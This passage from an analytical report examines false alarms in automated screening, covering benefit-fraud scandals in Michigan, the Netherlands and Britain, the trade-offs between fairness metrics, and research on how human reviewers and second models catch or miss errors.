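If a test requires 50% overlap with the labelled box and a model draws a loose box around a gun that overlaps by only 40%, the result counts as a miss, even though an airport officer would still open the bag and find the gun. This measure also can't score a chatbot that answers "there is a gun next to the shoes", because the chatbot draws no box.

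An airport needs to know what share of dangerous bags the system stops and what share of harmless bags it sends for a search. The box scores could be the same whether three false boxes appear in one bag, causing one unnecessary search, or in three separate bags, causing three.

The test should also include scanners that didn't supply the training data. Manufacturers use different detectors, colours and image processing, so the same suitcase can look different on two machines. This distribution shift can affect purpose-built detection models too, so a model that performs well on one airport's scanners might need more training before another airport could use it.

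### What adaptation could change

Fraud detection researchers could measure the effect of fine-tuning because they tested the same models before and after it. The Home Office's pilot compared officials with and without its tool, so it can't show whether a newer or specially trained model would produce fewer faulty summaries. Adding references to the transcript would make invented details easier to check without further training of the model, but finding omissions would still require a second search of the transcript for important facts missing from the summary.

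An agency could give its translation software a checked list of military ranks, place names and family terms in Pashto and Dari. This might prevent some of the errors that translators have reported, but it can't correct grammatical errors such as confusing "I" with "we".

Training on X-ray scans seems more important for baggage, because X-ray images follow different physical rules from photographs. This is a strong reason to expect a general model to do worse than an adapted one, but we can't infer from it how large the gap is or how much of it would remain on an unfamiliar scanner.

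## Who bears the cost of false alarms, and is it shared evenly?

The person flagged usually bears most of the harm from a false alarm, and the organisation that raised it may see only a small part. The harm is also uneven, because some groups are falsely flagged more often and the same mistake hurts some people more than others. The best measurements come from public benefit systems in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain. These systems used rules, data matching or purpose-built models, so the measurements are evidence of how false alarms affect people, but not of how often a consumer-trained model would raise them.

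### What each kind of false alarm costs

| False alarm | Who pays | How soon someone can undo it | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined payment | The shop loses a sale, and the customer has to pay another way | Minutes, if the customer has another card | A lost fee and perhaps a complaint |
| Frozen account | The customer, who may miss a rent payment | Days or weeks | Calls and complaints, but not the customer's late fees |
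| Stopped benefit | The family | Weeks or months | Calls, appeals and repayments |
| Isolated computer | The employer and its staff | Minutes or hours, once an analyst has checked it | Most of the cost |
| Missed flight | The traveller | Never, though a later flight limits the damage | The length of the check |
| Detention | The detained person and their family | Release ends it but can't give back the time | The price of the place, and the error only if someone proves it |

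Except for benefits, the times are rough expectations, because public measurements are scarce.

An employer that isolates its own computers has a good reason to limit false alarms, since its staff can't work until their computers are reconnected. A bank has less reason to. Suppose it earns $2 on an honest $100 payment and loses $100 if it approves a fraudulent one. By the cost formula for thresholds, it should refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 2/102, or about 2%. But if refusing an honest payment also costs the shop $20 in profit and the customer $10 worth of trouble, the total cost is $32 and the threshold should be 32/132, or about 24%. The bank therefore gains by refusing a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, even though the refusal does more harm than good overall. Real banks have some reason to refuse fewer payments than this, because customers who are refused too often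 may leave.

A benefits office or border agency doesn't even have that reason, since the people it flags can't take their business elsewhere.

### Michigan's automatic accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person check MiDAS's conclusions and had automatically imposed large fines.

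Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of the cases found 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave somewhat lower figures for the full review.

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
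| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%. Nobody had appealed any of them. Appeals had settled only another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so an agency that treated the lack of an appeal as agreement would have thought its system was nearly always right.

Most of the reversals concerned people who had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS could therefore correctly detect an overpayment but wrongly classify it as fraud, which carried the penalty. In other cases, the agency misinterpreted wages that employers had reported for a whole quarter. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight. If a program spreads the wages evenly over 13 weeks, the claimant seems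 to have earned $500 in every week of unemployment.

Undoing the damage took much longer than causing it. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants had sued in 2015 over the seizure of their property without due process, and the Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement seven years later. Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused could claim a share. A judge gave final approval 15 months after the announcement, more than ten years after the first accusations.

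### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The applicant's nationality was one of the risk factors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most had low incomes, and people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021).

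About 69,600 parents had applied to the Dutch government's compensation scheme by the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government had recognised 43,753 of them as wronged and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, a total of nearly €1.8 billion. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The calculation includes €500 for distress for every half-year the problems lasted and, for other material damage, a quarter of the amount the parent lost.

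Compensation on this scale also needs careful review. About 14,740 of the recognised parents had failed an initial check and were accepted only after officials examined their files more closely. Parents had filed 19,903 objections to the scheme's decisions, and about 8,700 were still open.

By February 2024 the state had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of the parents' debts and arrears, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024).

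These sums measure the harm only roughly, and we can't attribute all of it to the scoring model, because officials' own investigations and harsh demands for repayment also did much of the damage. Some parents may receive more than they lost because of the fixed minimum, and the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that press reports of possible overcompensation have raised questions in parliament. But the sums give an idea of how much false accusations can cost the government that makes them, even if it pays years later.

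### British child benefit and travel records

In August 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, began stopping child benefit for parents who seemed to have moved abroad. The Home Office compared benefit claims with airline data and passed on the names of people who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then opened an enquiry, suspended the payments immediately and asked the parents to prove that they lived in Britain.

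A pilot in 2024 had gone fairly well. From a random sample of 200,000 claimants, HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 of the parents ineligible. The other 1,938 were false positives, a false positive rate of about 1%. Experienced staff had cleared 527 of these by checking payroll records for a current British job before anyone stopped a payment. HMRC had only temporary staff for the first full rollout and considered this check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process.

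The table uses figures from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Found eligible, or cleared by payroll records | 46% | 59% |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

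The true share of ineligible parents in the rollout may be somewhat higher than 38%, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. Even so, HMRC suspended the benefits of thousands of families who were entitled to them.

Many of the parents affected had only been on holiday. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who lost his benefit in 2025 over a five-day trip to Vienna in 2023, although he had flown out of and back into Heathrow. Other parents had cancelled a trip after the airline sent in their details, or had returned by ferry or train, which the data didn't cover.

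The gaps in the data affected some groups more than others. Families in Northern Ireland often fly from Dublin because it is cheaper, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. Someone who flew out of Belfast, landed in Dublin and drove home across the open border seemed never to have returned. Travellers to most European countries also received a form with 73 questions instead of the pilot's 14. Self-employed parents don't appear in the payroll records, so the check that automatically cleared many employees couldn't clear them.

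By mid-November, HMRC had finished 76% of the eligible parents' cases, leaving about 3,400 families waiting. By the end of December it had finished 93%, leaving about 1,000. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so a six-week suspension would withhold about £270. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but a family that had borrowed money for food in the meantime would still have owed interest.

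HMRC's measures showed little of this. It tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it saved, but it had no direct measure of claimants' experience and couldn't tell the auditors how long an average family had waited. Formal complaints about child benefit didn't rise. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, when calls increased and members of Parliament began to intervene. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. They were fewer than one in 250 of those it had found eligible or cleared, so the amount of compensation is almost useless as a measure of the total harm.

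HMRC had also estimated that its checks would save £14 for every £1 it spent. This figure includes the department's spending, but not the time parents had to spend gathering bank statements and letters from doctors and schools.

In March 2026 HMRC restarted the checks with better data and restored the early payroll check. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. This delay reduces the harm of each false positive even if the matching is no more accurate.

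### Two meanings of equal treatment

An agency that wants to share false alarms fairly has to choose a definition of fairness. *Equal false positive rates* means that harmless people are equally likely to be flagged in every group. *Equal precision* means that a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. These two definitions usually conflict when one group has a higher base rate than the other.

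Suppose two groups each have 100,000 people. The base rate of fraud is 2% in group A and 0.5% in group B, and the detector has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Harmless people flagged | 980 | 995 |
| Precision | 62% | 29% |

A harmless person has the same 1% chance of being flagged in either group. But about seven in ten of group B's flags will be false alarms, compared with fewer than four in ten of group A's.

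Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, explains the conflict by rearranging the formula for precision:

f = (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × r,

where f is the false positive rate, b the base rate and r the recall. If the two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, the formula must give them different false positive rates, unless the detector makes no false alarms at all. To raise group B's precision to 62% while keeping its recall at 80%, the agency would have to reduce its false positive rate to about 0.25%. Harmless people in group A would then be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

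The agency could equalize both measures by letting recall differ between the groups, but the result might be absurd. In this example, it could lower group A's precision to 29% by catching only about 20% of that group's frauds while still flagging 1% of its harmless members.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, harmless people have the same average score across groups, and so do real cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Otherwise, a better model can narrow the gaps, but no adjustment of the scores will remove them entirely.

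The choice between false positive rate and precision should depend on what a flag does. If it leads to detention or a stopped benefit, the false positive rate seems more important, because it measures an innocent person's risk of being harmed. Precision matters more to an investigator deciding how much suspicion a flag justifies.

Neither measure includes how much harm a false positive does. The average burden on harmless people in a group is their false positive rate multiplied by the average harm from a false positive. If a frozen account costs a wealthy customer £20 in inconvenience and a poor one £200 in late fees and borrowing, the average burden on harmless poor customers would be ten times as large even if both groups had the same false positive rate.

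### The British welfare department's figures

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes some of the statistics needed to compare groups. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. A model scores these requests, and staff review those it rates as high risk. DWP trained the model specifically for this task, using the outcomes of past requests, according to its public design record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

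Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's later fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The table compares two groups with a reference group, which has a value of 1.

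| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

The model's precision was thus almost the same for both nationality groups. But non-UK nationals were still much more likely to have a legitimate request held up for review. DWP published only ratios, but they are enough to calculate a minimum. Let R be the share of UK nationals' requests that the model refers, and P its precision for them. The share of requests that the model refers wrongly is R(1 − P) for UK nationals and 2.27R(1 − 0.97P) for others. The second divided by the first is

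2.27 × (1 − 0.97P) / (1 − P),

which is at least 2.27 whatever the value of P. For people aged 55 to 65 the same calculation gives at least 2.80, and about 4 if the precision for the reference group is 50%. This group's result is harder to defend, because its members were both referred more often and less likely to be refused.

DWP concluded that concerns of discrimination or harm were minimal, though it will retrain the model to reduce the disparities. Its best argument is that a false positive does little harm. Among requests that the model referred and staff then approved, the median payment came one day later than for requests without a fraud check. One day matters to someone who has no money for food, and a median doesn't show the longest waits. The same disparity would do much more harm if each flag stopped a benefit for two months.

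The assessment also counts every refusal by staff as a correct referral, even if the reviewer wrongly refused an honest claimant. Reviewer bias could therefore make the model's precision look equal across groups when it isn't. DWP couldn't measure disparities by ethnicity because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown it that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. This is an important difference from the Dutch case, but a model can refer people of one nationality more often even without data on nationality. For example, recent immigrants tend to have newer bank accounts and shorter address histories, so a model that used either would affect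 them more.

### How a consumer-trained model can add bias

A consumer-trained model can bring in bias from everyday data, which may have nothing to do with fraud at the agency that uses it.

One cause of uneven false alarms is that some groups are rare in the training data. This may contribute to the regional gaps in age estimation and the demographic gaps in face matching. A text model can have the same problem if most of its training text about household finances comes from people with salaries and mortgages. It may flag regular transfers to relatives abroad as suspicious, though they are routine for many immigrant families.

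A model can also learn harmful associations about groups that its training data mentions often. Fraudulent emails from a supposed Nigerian prince are a common joke on the English-speaking internet. A language model trained on such text might flag orders from people with Nigerian names as suspicious, even at a shop where Nigerian customers commit no more fraud than anyone else. Deleting the nationality field wouldn't prevent this, because the name, email address and delivery address contain similar information.

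Dialect can have the same effect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, then asked for judgements about the speakers. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English. The study tested GPT-4 and older models, and a hypothetical trial differs from a visa decision. But the finding is a reason to worry about programs that screen applicants' social media posts, where people write informally.

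A bank can test for such associations by changing one detail at a time. For example, it could run 1,000 honest orders through the model twice, once with common English names and once with common Nigerian ones. If the model flags 50 orders with the English names and 80 with the Nigerian ones, the names caused the difference. This test can still miss bias, because real customers from the two groups may also differ in address and shopping habits, and the model may react to those.

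Fine-tuning on the bank's records can weaken a misleading association, but it can also introduce new ones from those records. Suppose 1% of customers in each of two groups commit fraud, and the bank has investigated 10% of group A but only 2% of group B. It will have caught 0.1% of group A and 0.02% of group B committing fraud. If it labels everyone else honest, a model trained on these labels will estimate that group A is five times as risky as group B. The bank would then investigate group A even more often and find more fraud there, which would seem to confirm the model.

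The 2025 and 2026 tests of language models described so far provide little evidence of the size of these effects in fraud or immigration work. The error rates from Lin and colleagues and from Tan and colleagues are averages over all orders or payments. Splitting the test data by group afterwards may not help much, because some groups could be too small. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-4B flagged 10.6% of 4,520 honest orders. If 5% of those orders came from one minority, that group would have only 226 orders, and a measured rate of 10.6% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 15%. So we don't yet know whether today's general models flag honest people of some nationalities more often than others in these tasks, or by how much.

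### The victims of missed cases

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real cases, which also have victims. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25. Its first rollout found about 9,000 parents who weren't entitled to their payments, and HMRC expects the 23,794 enquiries to save about £60 million. Taxpayers bear the losses from both fraud and error, though most come from parents who forgot to report a change.

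Misses can also fall unevenly. If a bank's scam detector misses more scams in Urdu than in English, Urdu speakers will lose more money to scammers, even if the detector never wrongly blocks one of their payments. A bank that compares only false positive rates would consider this detector fair. For systems that protect the person being checked, recall in each group is at least as important as the false positive rate.

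Checking everyone equally would spread the burden, but it could also make it much larger. HMRC considered asking all child benefit claimants to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. If each of the 6.9 million families spent 15 minutes on this, it would take about 1.7 million hours. HMRC confirmed 8,829 parents as eligible in the first rollout without the payroll check. If each had spent three hours proving it, the total would have been about 26,500 hours. Targeted checks can thus save most people trouble, which is a good argument for them if the few who are wrongly flagged keep receiving their money while they reply.

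Removing the software would not remove bias either. People chose nationality as a risk factor in the Netherlands, and British immigration officers working without software have wrongly judged hundreds of children to be adults. In Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had also gone to an investigator, compared with 85% of those made by the computer alone, although the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Nearly 10,000 wrong findings had still involved an investigator.

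## Can human reviewers catch the errors at scale?

Human reviewers can remove many false flags, but they also confirm some. When real cases are rare, wrongly confirming even a small share of the false flags can produce more wrong confirmations than correct ones. In experiments, people often mistake one stranger's face for another's, favour an answer a machine has already given them, and miss rare targets. An agency can organise the review to reduce these errors, but reviewers who see only flagged cases can't catch the ones the system missed.

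### The workload

In the border example, the system flags 90 wanted travellers and about 10,000 others. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each false alarm, the reviews take about 2,500 hours, or between one and two years of full-time work for one person. A border agency has enough staff for that. But if reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, they misidentify about 500 innocent people as wanted, and the agency finds at most 90 people who are.

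If reviewers confirm a share h of the real flags and a share w of the false ones, the precision after review is

90h / (90h + 10,000w).

If reviewers confirm every correct flag and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, about 15% of the travellers they confirm are wanted persons. To raise that share to half, they could wrongly confirm only 0.9% of the false flags.

Human reviewers can't make up for a detector that raises far too many alarms. On the Canadian network, XGBoost would flag about 274,500 harmless flows in every million. Even at one minute each, checking them would take more than 4,500 hours.

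### How well people match faces

A border reviewer often has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. When a student walked up to an officer's desk, a laptop showed the officer a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one for ten seconds. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

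Real impostors may be harder to catch than those in the study. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from 17 students of each sex. A real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them.

Officers with long careers were no more accurate than recent recruits. In a later test with pairs of photographs, 27 officers did about as well as 38 students. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong. Accuracy varied greatly between individuals, so the researchers recommend using tests to select staff.

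Search software can make the reviewer's task harder, because it finds the strangers who look most like the person being searched for. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people saw a passport photograph and the eight most similar faces that Cognitec's software had found among more than a million. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the same person. Participants had to pick it out or say that it wasn't there.

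| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who use such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The examiners' result is encouraging, but there were only seven of them, and the study can't show whether training or natural ability made them better.

If border reviewers accepted 14% of false matches, as the Sydney officers did, they would wrongly confirm 1,400 travellers instead of 500. Reviewers with 15 minutes and a travel history to consult might do much better than officers with ten seconds and a photograph, but the agency would have to measure this.

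### When the machine answers first

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this bias in aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. According to an older review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is heavy.

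Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers from 343 of them. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another person. Each pair had the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the rest, so the labels gave no useful information.

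| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of such a change. *Sensitivity* measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the *criterion* measures how much similarity they require before answering "same":

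sensitivity = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

H is the share of same-person pairs that the volunteers judge to be the same, and F is the share of different-person pairs that they judge to be the same. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. The criterion was 0.16 without a label, 0.05 with the "same" label and 0.27 with the "different" label. The labels didn't reliably change sensitivity, which measures how well the volunteers could tell the faces apart, but the volunteers required less evidence to choose the answer the label gave.

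Labels attributed to a human had the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people than said they distrusted computers. A reviewer who can see a colleague's verdict may therefore be no more independent than one who can see the software's.

Asking reviewers for their own judgement first doesn't fully solve the problem if they can change it later. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces before and after seeing a system's answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by following it every time. On the six pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They were most likely to give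 up a correct answer when they had guessed it.

People also overrule good advice. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the system was right about all 160 pairs of faces, and participants knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Its advice helped, but nobody got every pair right. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more inclined to answer "match" than people who also saw a similarity score, which made them more likely to miss the few mismatches. Showing the score is an easy improvement, because it lets the reviewer see which results are borderline.

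Poor pictures could make automation bias worse. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's answer influenced human judgments more when the faces were masked, which makes them harder to match.

### Why reviewers miss rare targets

About 0.9% of the flagged travellers in the border example are wanted. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss targets much more often when they are this rare. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If border reviewers also missed 30%, they would release 27 of the 90 wanted travellers who were flagged.

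*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "nothing there". Their criterion for answering shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change reliably. The shift was not significantly smaller in professionals than in novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that there is nothing to find, which partly explains the shift.

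Immediate feedback made the shift larger. If feedback nearly always confirms that nothing was there, people learn to expect nothing. Feedback may therefore help officers learn to compare faces but make them less alert to rare impostors. Experiments with constant feedback may also exaggerate the problem for reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right.

At a passport gate, automation bias and the rare-target effect both make a reviewer more likely to accept an impostor, because the software reports a match and nearly every earlier traveller was honest. In a watchlist search, automation bias makes the reviewer more likely to accept a reported match, but the rare-target effect makes them more likely to reject it, because they have just cleared a hundred false matches in a row. Nobody can predict from these experiments which effect would be stronger there.

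The rare-target effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

### Alert fatigue

Analysts in a security operations centre may never investigate some alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines *alert fatigue* as beginning when at least one of three measures exceeds what the centre can tolerate: the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the decline in the quality of decisions.

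A typical large company's centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, according to figures cited in *Cutting the Fuse* (2025). Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 35 full-time analysts. A centre with ten analysts would have to leave most alerts unread or give each one less than a minute and a half.

Rest may not be enough to keep reviewers accurate. In *Face matching in a long task*, neither enforced breaks nor moving to another desk maintained people's accuracy. Security teams can reduce reviewers' workload with rules that suppress familiar false alarms, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these rules accumulate and persist. A rule written for a harmless backup program could hide an attacker who later uses the same program to steal files.

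### Reviewing what language models write

A language model produces fluent explanations, which make its advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. A reviewer who reads in such an explanation that an email address is new may not check when it was first used.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from a language-model application. They agreed on 83.3%, which sounds good, but people who approve most answers will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

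kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their kappa was 0.359, which implies they would have agreed on about 74% of cases by chance. One of the two agreed with the application's automatic check no more often than expected by chance.

This small test measured answer quality, not fraud or border decisions. Controlled trials of people reviewing language models in security work seem scarce, so we must rely largely on the face-matching experiments and results from live use. Home Office officials, for example, rarely reported faulty asylum summaries.

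### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they assume without good evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He says the policies then give a false sense of security, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the reviewer, and both the agency and its vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wants institutional oversight to replace individual reviewers as the main safeguard.

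One reply is that well-designed review improves outcomes. Experienced staff in HMRC's pilot cleared 527 parents before anyone stopped their payments, and EU staff rejected at least five in six of the air passengers flagged by automatic screening. The specialist examiners in Sydney did far better than ordinary staff. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which statistically combining independent human and machine judgements was more accurate than using either alone.

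These examples show that review can work, but Green's argument is about agencies that assume it does. The Sydney office had trained staff with years of experience, and only a test revealed that they matched faces no better than students. Adding a person can even make decisions worse, as in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, where people who made the final decision with the system's advice were less accurate than the system alone. The participants were untrained and saw each pair for at most ten seconds, so professionals might do better. An agency can answer Green's argument only by measuring its own reviewers' errors, with and without the system.

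### Comparing ways to organise the review

The table compares six arrangements for the border example, on the assumption that each check takes 15 minutes and that a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false flags and wrongly clears 10% of real ones.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews every flag | Most false flags, but no misses | About 2,520 hours |
| Two independent reviewers must both confirm | Most of one reviewer's wrong confirmations | About 145 more hours if the second checks only confirmed flags |
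| Reviewer judges before seeing the machine's answer | Errors that the reviewer would have copied from the machine | About 5,050 hours if half the cases are unflagged |
| People review only uncertain cases | False flags with scores near the threshold | About 500 hours if a fifth of flags are uncertain |
| Random audit of unflagged cases | Misses | 2,500 hours per 10,000 cases |
| A second model checks every flag | Errors that the two models don't share | About $1,100 at AIDA's cost per alert |

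With one reviewer, the agency would confirm 81 wanted persons and 500 innocent people. If a second reviewer checked these 581 and made errors independently of the first, 73 wanted persons and 25 innocent people would remain. That is a large improvement for little extra work, but the agency would miss eight more wanted persons.

Much of this benefit disappears if both reviewers make the same mistakes, as with two automated checks. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict. The agency should also mix in flags that the first reviewer cleared, because otherwise the second would know that a colleague had confirmed every case. Research on breast screening gives some support for using two readers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

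Hiding the machine's answer doesn't help if reviewers see only flagged cases, because they already know what the machine concluded. The agency would have to add unflagged cases, which roughly doubles the work if there are as many of them as flags. It should also record the reviewer's first judgement and combine it with the machine's by a fixed rule, since people who can revise their answers may give up correct ones. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the two.

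Referring only uncertain cases to reviewers saves the most staff time, but it misses errors the software makes with high confidence. If an innocent traveller gets a very high score because he resembles a wanted man, no one reviews the match. The referred cases may also be the hardest for people to judge. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that humans and face recognition software tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces.

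A second model can check the first at low cost and without fatigue. In alert triage, AIDA's three copies of GPT-4.1 missed far fewer attacks than a single copy did. But a second model can be swayed, as a person can. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false earlier verdict can change a model's judgement even when the model can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of earlier verdicts can also remove helpful corrections. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of scientific peer review, language models overrated papers that language models had written. A model that checks another model's explanations might be too lenient for the same reason, so an agency should test it on cases that the first model got wrong.

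### Finding the misses

An audit of flagged cases can measure precision but can't reveal misses, because all the misses are among the unflagged cases. Suppose an auditor correctly identifies all 90 wanted persons among the flagged travellers. The audit result would be the same whether the system had missed 10 other wanted persons or 900, but its recall would be 90% in the first case and about 9% in the second.

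Random audits of unflagged cases work well when misses are fairly common. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-4B cleared about 4,300 orders, of which about 270 were fraudulent. Auditing 500 of them would find about 32 frauds, enough for a rough estimate of recall. At the border, however, the ten missed travellers are among almost 10 million. To find one on average, auditors would need to check about a million people, which would take 250,000 hours.

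An agency can check more cases where misses are likely, such as those with scores just below the threshold, and correct for the uneven sampling. The estimated number of misses is

N<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> / n<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> / n<sub>2</sub> + …,

where N is the number of unflagged cases in each score range, n the number that auditors check and x the number of real cases they find. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 of the 10,000 payments just below the threshold and finds 12 frauds. It also checks 1,000 of the other 984,000 and finds none. The estimate is 120 missed frauds, but the empty sample is still compatible with almost 3,000 more among the other payments.

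For very rare targets, planted cases are more practical. A border agency could add 200 of its own staff to a test watchlist, send them through the gates and count how many the system flags. This could overestimate recall, because staff who look straight at the camera may be easier to recognise than people trying to avoid detection. White and colleagues suggest testing reviewers in a similar way, by inserting known matches into the lists they check and measuring how many they miss.

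### Why appeals matter

A reviewer usually sees the same records as the software, so both can be misled by the same gap. HMRC's staff could not have learned from airline data, however carefully they checked it, that a family had come home by ferry. The parents knew, and could send a ticket or a letter from their child's school as evidence. An asylum seeker can likewise point out that a summary omits an arrest, if she is allowed to see the summary.

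Appeals mostly reveal false positives, because a fraudster the system missed has no reason to complain. Victims can reveal some of the missed fraud, for example when a cardholder disputes a payment that the bank approved.

Michigan's unappealed fraud findings showed that successful appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. Suppose reviewers confirm the flags on 500 innocent travellers and 81 wanted ones, and 7% of the innocent travellers appeal and win. The agency would see 35 successful appeals and might conclude that 6% of its confirmed flags were wrong, when the true share is 86%. To get a better estimate, it could contact a random sample of the people who didn't appeal, explain why the system flagged them and ask for their evidence.

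## What do the rules require, and what should be tested before use?

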